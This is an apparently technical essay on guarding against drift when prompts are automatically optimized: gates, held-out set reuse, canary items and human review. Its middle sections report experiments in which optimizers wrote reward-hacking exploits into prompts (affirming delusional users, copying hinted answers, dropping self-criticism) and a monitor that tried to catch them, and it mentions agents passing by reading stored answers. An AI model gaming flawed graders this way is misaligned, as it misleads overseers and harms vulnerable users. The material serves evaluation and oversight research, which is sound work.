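Developers often work in the range shown in the top rows of this table. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out items.

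Small sets also make a strict gate reject good prompts. Suppose a new prompt is exactly as reliable as the seed, but replies vary by chance, so that on average one item in 150 newly violates a given requirement and one is repaired. That is close to the highest noise floor that Han and Kim measured. A zero-regression rule would then reject the prompt about 35% of the time, whenever new violations outnumber repairs. If $r$ is the chance of a false rejection on one requirement, the chance of at least one false rejection over $k$ independent requirements is $1-(1-r)^k$. The table compares the zero-regression rule with one that tolerates a net loss of three items, or 2 percentage points.

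| Requirements checked | False rejection, zero regression | False rejection, margin of three items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 57% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 82% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 97% | 6.6% |

Real requirements often fail together, as they did when replies hit the length limit, so the true figures would rise more slowly. Even so, a rule that allows no regressions across a long list of requirements will reject most harmless changes.

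A margin also makes drift easier to miss. If the check allows three refund promises in 150 items, the reassuring rewrite would pass about 15% of the time, compared with 0.2% if it allows none. It therefore makes sense to set the margin separately for each requirement. In the invented example, the seed never promised a refund, so chance variation is unlikely to cause false alarms and the owner can allow no promises, while still allowing a margin for citations.

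*ESCROW* (2026) uses a relative margin for each category of case. A new version must keep at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the baseline's pass rate in every category. With $\epsilon$ at 5% and a baseline of 90%, the floor is 85.5%. Here too, the baseline should be the original seed, not the previous prompt.

Another approach is to require evidence that the new prompt is better. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the items that an edit to an agent's skill file fixes and the items it breaks. It accepts the edit only if the fixes outnumber the breakages by more than chance would explain and the share of previously solved items that break stays under a cap. If fixes and breakages are weighted equally, an edit with five fixes and three breakages fails the first condition ($p=0.36$), while one with eight fixes and no breakages passes it ($p=0.004$).

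The usual gate, which accepts any edit that raises the average score, let edits break between 2.5% and 42.8% of the items the agent had already solved. SAGE lowered that share in 19 of 20 settings and matched it in the other. It also had the highest final score in all 20, so the added caution didn't lower performance there.

Wang and colleagues apply this test to the score itself, and it doesn't carry over directly to an unscored requirement. Nobody expects a rewrite to improve compliance with the ban on promises, so the owner needs evidence that compliance hasn't become worse. A small test that finds no significant loss doesn't provide that evidence, because it would miss most losses. If 10% of items change by chance in either direction, the owner needs about 1,500 items to show with 95% confidence that the net loss is below 2 points, and even then a harmless prompt passes only 80% of the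 time.

### How a held-out set wears out

GEPA uses the same held-out tasks throughout the search and again to pick the winner, so the winner's score on them is partly luck. If $k$ candidates are all exactly as good as the seed, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between candidate and seed from item to item. With 100 items, 20 candidates and $\sigma=0.323$, that is 7.9 points.

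Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading a held-out set can be when it is also used to make choices. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random features, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. They then built a classifier from 500 features that seemed to predict the labels in both halves. It appeared over 63% accurate on both halves, but its expected accuracy on new examples was 50% because the labels were random.

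Their remedy, the reusable holdout, restricts what the held-out set reveals. Thresholdout compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

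The formal guarantee needs far more data than prompt developers have. With the constants in the proof, getting answers accurate to within 10 points for 100 prompts, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one, would take about 1.4 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, so the method may help with smaller sets, though the guarantee would not apply.

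*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* keeps a test set that the optimizers never use. It cites the reusable holdout but doesn't apply it. To estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce, it takes the item-by-item differences between the selected prompt and the seed, shifts their average to zero, flips their signs at random and keeps the best of $k$ such draws. It repeats this 20,000 times. These are the results in points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

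| Run | Candidates | Selection items | Gain on selection items | Median gain from luck | Gain on untouched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only the gain that was clearly too large to be luck carried over to the test. The 6.2-point loss came from an edit that added an instruction to include qualifiers, so the model answered "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was "8,211".

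Checking whether a gain is larger than luck would explain is not a reliable way to decide whether to adopt a prompt, though. With another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA selection set, which luck alone would rarely produce, but lost 3.2 points on the test set. SkillOpt's starting score was only 62.0% on the selection set, while the baseline prompt scored 82.2% on the test set, so an unusually low starting measurement may have inflated the gain.

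The practical solution is to keep a third set of items for a single use at the end. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes three attempts to optimize prompts that check AI-written clinical notes. Scores rose by five to seven points on a set of 20 consultations, but those gains did not appear on a held-out set of 47. The later attempts were required to measure the existing prompts on the held-out set before the search, run the winning prompt on it once, and write a new prompt file only if the winner did better there. These attempts produced no new prompt file.

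### What the proposer may see

A gate stays reliable for more uses if it reveals less. Suppose the refund shop's optimizer searches using its own data and submits finished prompts, one at a time, to a gate with 150 secret questions. The gate returns only pass or fail, and the search ends at the first pass. A prompt that makes promises in 4% of replies has a 0.2% chance of passing. If the optimizer submits ten such prompts, the chance that any of them passes is at most 2.2%, because between attempts it learns only that the last one failed. This limit follows from an argument by Dwork and colleagues that counts the possible sequences of answers. If the gate also returns the failed questions, the optimizer can write a prompt that avoids promises on exactly those questions, and the limit no longer holds.

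The production system that Wahi describes has this kind of boundary. A coordinating program makes a fixed split between training and held-out cases, with the same proportion of passes and failures in each part. The models that diagnose failures and write edits receive only training cases. After each round, the coordinator takes only the pass rate from the held-out cases and raises a warning if the training score has risen but the held-out score hasn't. One of the models also checks new text for stretches of about ten or more words copied from a training case.

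Most of these held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi calls such a score a smoke alarm. Only the largest suite supported a stronger conclusion. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi points out in the later paper that even a single number carries information if it repeatedly influences which prompt to keep or when to stop, so this arrangement also needs a final check on an untouched set.

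A canary item tests whether the boundary has held. The answer marked correct is one that ordinary reasoning should not produce, so a pass suggests that the answer has leaked or that the scorer is broken. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One contract case wrongly required the model to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Some runs passed all 47 cases, including this one, because the agents could access stored answers. Without that access, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases.

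The refund shop's owner could write a canary question whose marked answer cites a policy paragraph that doesn't exist. The canary has to stay out of the training tasks, where it would act as a wrong label and push the optimizer toward inventing paragraphs. It should also stay out of the main score. A pass is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating, since an ambiguous question or a bug can also cause one. A canary can't detect ordinary drift, because a prompt that promises refunds to half the customers would fail it, just as an honest prompt should.

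If an edit fails its checks, Wahi's system lets the proposer revise it up to three times, then restores the last good prompt if the edit still fails. Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had been read and approved by a model reviewer but lowered the pass rate when run, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases are good evidence for running a prompt before adopting it.

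The system decides whether to keep an edit by comparing pass rates on the scored cases, so a developer has to add the unscored requirements to that comparison. In one run on 100 cases, testing used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the edits used about 15,000. So it makes sense to start with the checks that use the fewest tokens, such as whether the required output format is still intact. The owner should keep the old prompt after adopting a new one, although restoring it won't undo promises already made to customers.

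### When the test differs from real use

A random sample of questions will often miss a rare situation. Suppose one customer in 500 asks about a gift someone else bought, and the assistant should not reveal the buyer's order. A sample of 150 questions has a 74% chance of containing no such question. The owner has to write these questions on purpose, as Han and Kim did with their unanswerable ones. The results then show how the assistant handles gifts, but not how often it makes mistakes overall.

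The test items should also differ from the training items in the ways that future requests will. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested its final prompt on 500 tasks covering 254 topics, none of which had appeared during optimization. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain is smaller than the one on the 24 tasks used to select the prompt, but it is much better evidence that the improvement will last.

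The same prompt can pass a behavioral check under one set of deployment settings and fail under another. A developer who tests with a generous token limit and deploys with a tight one could adopt a prompt whose replies get cut off. Server conditions can also affect the results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, the same baseline prompt failed to return an answer to 40 of 250 mathematics problems in one run and to only one in another. If a developer tests the old prompt in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, when the server is busier, the new prompt can look worse than it is. Alternating between the prompts during testing avoids this.

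A passing result also applies only to the task model that produced it. Han and Kim planned to repeat their experiment with a second model but never did. The optimizers also behave differently from model to model. On HotpotQA, GEPA rewrote the seed for DeepSeek but left it unchanged for Qwen. When the refund shop changes its model, the owner should rerun the checks on both the optimized prompt and the seed, because the seed's stored results came from the old model and are no longer a fair baseline.

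## Can people catch drift by reading the optimized prompt?

Suppose a rewritten prompt tells the refund assistant to approve a refund for any customer who mentions a lawyer. A held-out test without such a customer would miss this, but the shop's owner could spot the instruction by reading the prompt for a minute. Optimized prompts are ordinary text, and a run usually ends with one winning prompt, so reading it takes far less time than writing hundreds of test questions.

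Reading the prompt works well for catching drift when the prompt openly tells the model to do something wrong, but much less well when a requirement has disappeared or the model no longer follows text that is still there. Language models did most of the reading in the main experiments, so there is less evidence about human reviewers.

### Exploits in plain words

The best case for catching drift by reading the prompt comes from Biddulph and Carroll, who ran GEPA in three environments with deliberately flawed scores. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed the prompts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B performed the tasks.

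| Environment | Task | What the score wrongly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | Giving the hinted answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with delusional ideas, given notes on their past conversations | Agreeing with users who trust AI blindly |
| Word Chain | Link two words through set phrases such as "fast food", then criticize each link | Leaving out the criticism, because the grader reads it and may reject the link |

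GEPA often wrote the exploit into the prompt. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt sorts users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic" and bans the model from doubting a believer's ideas. With this prompt, the model agreed with 92% of the trusting users.

Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 as a monitor to measure how often a prompt revealed the exploit. They calculated the monitor's recall, which is the share of test replies using the exploit for which the monitor found the exploit stated in the prompt. For comparison, they trained the same task model on the same scores with reinforcement learning. This method changes the weights and leaves no prompt to read, so the monitor read the model's written reasoning instead.

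Among models that used the exploit often, the monitor found it more consistently in prompts than in reasoning. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where recall was 0.93 for prompts from runs where the proposer was asked to look for exploits, and 0.01 for reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, recall from reasoning was 0.45 for the models that used the exploit most. That estimate rose to about 0.75 with a second judge, Claude Opus 5, which counted ambiguous reasoning more readily, so the advantage of prompts there is real but may be modest.

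The two judges disagreed on 18.0% of the reasoning samples but only 4.2% of the prompts. A prompt usually states an exploit as an instruction, while reasoning is vaguer. In one reasoning sample, the model wrote that the user believed the answer was A, tried to work out why, and eventually answered A without giving the user's belief as the reason.

### How much of this carries over to a developer?

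Three of the four versions of GEPA in these experiments had an instruction for the proposer to write down any strategy that raised the score, including exploits. A developer who wants a faithful prompt wouldn't include that instruction. In Hinted MMLU, it made almost no difference to recall. In Word Chain, ordinary GEPA found the exploit much less often, and when it did, recall was 0.32. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but that run is the closest match to what the refund shop's owner would face.

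Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, which favors prompts in the comparison with reasoning. For more complex exploits, such as those in programming tasks, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as reasoning, but not necessarily more.

A check on the monitor provides some direct evidence of how well people catch drift. Two annotators read 45 of the optimized prompts, using the same definitions as the monitor, and agreed on 44. They also agreed on 39 of 45 reasoning samples. In Targeted Sycophancy, both annotators found the exploit in 11 of 15 prompts, while the monitor found it in only 8. One of the three it missed told the model to validate worries about surveillance "as real, credible threats".

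So people can recognize a stated exploit at least as well as the monitor did, though two readers and 45 prompts are a small sample. The annotators also had a written description of the exploit, while someone looking for drift usually doesn't know which requirement is at risk.

### Removing the exploit

A reviewer who finds an exploit can delete it and keep the rest of the prompt, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitization. They used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human reviewer and gave it a description of the exploit to remove. In all three environments, the exploit became less common and the intended reward rose, while the flawed score fell.

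They then repeated the test without naming the exploit. The sanitizer received only a general definition of an exploit as any strategy that gains points through a flaw in the grading rather than by doing the task well. This worked about as well as the specific description in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but it hardly helped in Word Chain. The intended reward in the table runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the quality of the chain and to honest self-criticism.

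| Word Chain prompt | Replies without honest self-criticism | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 47.0% | 0.39 |
| Sanitized, exploit named | 24.7% | 0.49 |
| Sanitized, general definition | 43.4% | 0.41 |

The sanitizer left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. Instructions to copy a leaked answer or encourage a delusion look wrong in almost any prompt, so the sanitizer didn't need information about the task to spot them. The refund shop's problem is more like Word Chain. "Give a definite verdict" sounds like good customer service to anyone who hasn't read the owner's ban on promises, so a reviewer needs to see the seed and the list of requirements alongside the new prompt.

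A reviewer who knows about one exploit can still miss another. One sanitized Word Chain prompt no longer has its passage on self-criticism, but it still recommends linking "aircraft" to "completion" through "the", citing the phrases "The aircraft" and "The completion". It describes such links as "acceptable and high-scoring". The users' request rules these phrases out because it defines a set phrase as one whose meaning doesn't fully follow from its words. The sanitizer's instructions covered only missing self-criticism, so they didn't call for removing this advice.

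Deleting text can also create a rule that nobody wanted. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt covered "metaphysical, spiritual, paranoid, or existential questions". It told the model to affirm trusting users' ideas, but to kindly reject skeptical users' ideas and recommend professional support. The sanitizer removed the instruction for trusting users, so the instruction for skeptical users applied to everyone. This suits a user who thinks a black car is following them, but the model would also recommend professional support to someone who asks about the meaning of life. The edited prompt should therefore go through the held-out checks again.

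Sometimes a hint of the exploit still had an effect after the main statement of it was gone. A prompt that described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model used them to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such passages. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph's post on an earlier version of the work, argues that inspecting one prompt per run should be manageable. Both expectations are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test them on people.

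Long prompts are easier to review once they are shortened. Biddulph and Carroll had a model divide each prompt into segments, try removing different combinations of them, and record the score of each shorter version. Prompts could lose more than half their length while keeping at least 95% of their score, and the monitor found the exploit just as often. One prompt went from 742 characters to 208, and its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

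The short version shows a reviewer which instructions drive the score. But deploying it would be a mistake, because the method removes text that doesn't raise the score, including requirements that aren't scored. In one Hinted MMLU case, the shortened prompt still had the instruction to pick any option marked with a black square, but no longer had the instruction for the model to use its own knowledge when there was no square.

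### What the text doesn't show

Most of the exploits in these experiments were text that GEPA had added. Drift can also be an omission, which leaves nothing in the prompt for a reader to notice. In their definitions, Biddulph and Carroll told the monitor not to count a rigid output format that incidentally left no room for criticism. That was sensible for measuring stated exploits, but such a format would suppress criticism as effectively as an explicit ban.

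Reading a prompt also may not reveal bad behavior that the model already has. In an earlier version of Word Chain, with a weaker request for criticism, the task model rarely criticized itself under any prompt. GEPA therefore didn't have to write the exploit into the prompt, and a reviewer would have found no sign of it there.

Keeping a prompt's text intact doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way, either. Han and Kim found that prompts whose requirements had regressed still contained nearly every key phrase, and the frozen rule in the POLICY-1 experiment became much less effective even though its wording didn't change.

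In Hinted MMLU, the monitor also flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that caused little or no use of the exploit. Most of these prompts told the model to repeat an answer it had apparently given earlier in the conversation. The monitor had read them correctly, but the users' messages included the sentence "Don't anchor on your previous response", and the model often followed that instead. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the sentence, the average score under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A reviewer who reads only the system prompt can't predict whether the model will follow it when later text conflicts with it.

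Instructions can also interact within a prompt. In the earlier version of Word Chain, GEPA sometimes combined a ban on weak links with a requirement that every chain be exactly three words long. Each instruction is reasonable alone, but when no good three-word chain existed, the model typically gave a weak one without saying it was weak. Checking for such conflicts quickly gets harder as a prompt grows, because $n$ instructions form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten instructions make 45 pairs, and 60 make 1,770.

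Even experts can miss how a short, readable change interacts with other changes to a prompt. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make replies shorter. The line limited final responses to 100 words and included the instruction to "keep text between tool calls to 25 words or less" (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic had seen no regressions in weeks of internal testing. While investigating users' complaints, it then ran broader ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to measure their effect, and found a 3% drop in quality on two models. Anthropic removed the line on April 20 and explained that it had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

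An optimizer didn't make this edit, and neither reading nor testing revealed the problem. But the line doesn't mention code, and it reduces verbosity as intended. An optimizer can add a dozen lines like it in one run.

### How well do reviewers judge prompts?

Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers at their own company, Distyl AI, to rate optimized prompts. The raters gave 0 to 2 points each for readability, specification quality and ease of maintenance. The sample included one prompt from PrefPO and one from TextGrad for each of ten requests, and every prompt received three ratings.

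PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6, and TextGrad's averaged 2.60. The raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The averages may still reflect a real difference, since a model judge also preferred PrefPO's prompts, but a single colleague's opinion of a prompt would be weak evidence.

The ratings also measured quality, not fidelity. "Exactly 65 sentences" is at least as clear as "at least 50 sentences" and just as easy to read and maintain, though it changes the requirement. The blunt rewrite of the refund prompt would probably get high ratings for the same reasons, despite the promises it produces.

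People may agree more often when the question is narrower. Biddulph and Carroll's annotators, who had a precise definition and one thing to look for, differed on one prompt in 45. The tasks and prompts were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports asking a reviewer "Does this prompt still forbid promising a refund?" instead of "Is this a good prompt?"

Longer prompts are harder to review. For one request, TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long, while PrefPO's was 350. On a set of reasoning tasks, TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters.

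One experiment removed the review step to test its effect, but the reviewer was a language model. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes SkillPivot, a system that edits an agent's skill files after the agent fails a task. Before accepting an edit, SkillPivot has the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B read the old and new versions, without running the new one. The model gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the edit preserves the useful old rules and one for whether the new guidance applies beyond the failures that prompted it. SkillPivot accepts the edit only if both scores are at least 0.5.

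On ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require software tools, removing this review slightly raised accuracy for some groups of tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the reviewer rejected some useful edits. They argue that review still helps over many rounds by keeping bad edits from piling up. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of long runs to support it. The benchmark also scores only whether answers are correct, so its results would not show whether the reviewer had preserved a requirement that isn't scored. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether review prevents drift, and none on how well people would review edits.

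### When reviewers change their minds

A reviewer compares the prompt with what its author wants, but what the author wants can change during the review. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write automatic checks for a prompt that extracts up to three well-known entities from a tweet, and grade the model's replies as they worked. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad replies, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this change in a person's standards criteria drift, and it can happen even if the prompt stays the same.

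Some of these changes came from people discovering what they had wanted all along. One participant graded replies before choosing any criteria and found rules that the prompt didn't contain. The prompt said "Do not extract hashtags as entities", but participants understood this differently. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted no mention of Nike at all, while another wanted the company listed without the hash sign. If an optimizer had rewritten the line to spell out the second reading, the rewrite would have been drift for the first participant and faithful for the second, and a reader couldn't tell which from the seed's wording.

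Other changes look more like lowering the standard to suit the model. Two participants began by rejecting any reply in which an entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realized that the strict rule was unnecessary, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Similarly, after reading 50 friendly replies that promise the money is on its way, the refund shop's owner may start to find the ban on promises fussy.

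An outside fact can sometimes show whether the new prompt has corrected the original intent or lost it. If the new prompt counts the 30 days from delivery and the seed counted them from purchase, the owner can look up the shop's policy. The ban on promises has no such record, but it was included because a clerk makes the final decision. If that is still true, the reassuring rewrite has lost a requirement, even if its replies are pleasant. If the shop has since automated its approvals, the owner has grounds to drop the ban, regardless of the score. It therefore helps to write down the reason for each requirement before the optimizer runs, so that an attractive reply can't influence what the owner writes.

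A reviewer who changes a criterion has to apply the new version to replies from both prompts. Suppose the owner first requires a citation for every statement, then decides while reading the new prompt's replies that citing most statements is enough. These counts, out of 100 replies, are invented.

| Criterion | Seed | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement has a citation | 80 | 70 |
| Most statements have a citation | 92 | 85 |

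The seed is better by either criterion. But if the owner graded the seed's replies last week under the strict criterion and the new prompt's replies today under the loose one, the new prompt appears to have raised the score from 80 to 85.

Refusing to change any criterion causes problems too. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the reply was bad. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people form them in response to the replies they see. The owner can at least make each change deliberately by recording it in both the list of requirements and the seed, so that the next comparison starts from the corrected version.

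### The text, the changes or the replies?

A reviewer can read the new prompt alone, compare it with the seed, or compare replies to the same questions under both prompts. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each method would catch five kinds of drift in the refund prompt.

| Drift | New prompt alone | Comparison with the seed | Paired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to leave out citations | Visible if the reader knows that citations matter | Visible | Visible |
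| The citation sentence is gone | Easy to overlook | Visible | Visible if the model stops citing |
| A reassuring sentence next to the ban on promises | Visible if the reader connects the two | Visible as an addition | Visible in 4 replies out of 100 |
| A bad rule for one customer in 500 | Visible | Visible | Probably missed |
| The ban is intact but the model ignores it | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

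Comparing the new prompt with the seed takes little extra time, and it is better than reading the new prompt alone whenever the two methods give different results. A word-by-word comparison doesn't help when GEPA has turned one line into several pages, because it would mark nearly everything as new. The reviewer can instead take each requirement in the seed and find the sentence that now expresses it. The remaining sentences are additions, and the reviewer can ask what problem each one solves.

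A developer who saves every round of a GEPA run can often find where a sentence first appeared and which failures prompted it. Many developers don't keep such records. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners left 78% of their prompt changes undocumented. Asking the optimizer for minimal edits also makes it easier to compare the optimized prompt with the original. With that instruction, PrefPO's prompts were 2.2 times as long as the originals, compared with 4.7 times without it.

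Of the three, only paired replies can reveal a requirement the model has stopped following. The reviewer should not know which prompt produced which reply, because someone who has just read a carefully worded ban may judge the replies more generously. PrefPO applies the same idea to its model judge, which sees the replies but neither prompt, so that it judges the prompts only by their results. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study asked for a tool of this kind, which would show at a glance how an edit changed the results across many outputs.

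Reading pairs at random wastes most of the reviewer's attention, because most replies will be fine under both prompts. A program can select pairs whose replies get different results from an automatic check, along with some that involve rare or risky situations. It can also check whatever people judge badly. Several of Shankar and colleagues' participants didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which code measures exactly. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while grading, and some stopped after ten grades. The owner could therefore check one criterion at a time, reading 20 selected pairs for promises and then again for citations.

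If the reviewer can't work out what an added sentence is for, the owner can delete it from a copy of the prompt and run the checks on both versions. If the shorter version does no worse on any score or requirement, the owner can remove the sentence for good. Each sentence tested this way needs an extra run, so it makes sense to start with those that mention grading, forbid expressions of doubt or tell the model what to leave out.
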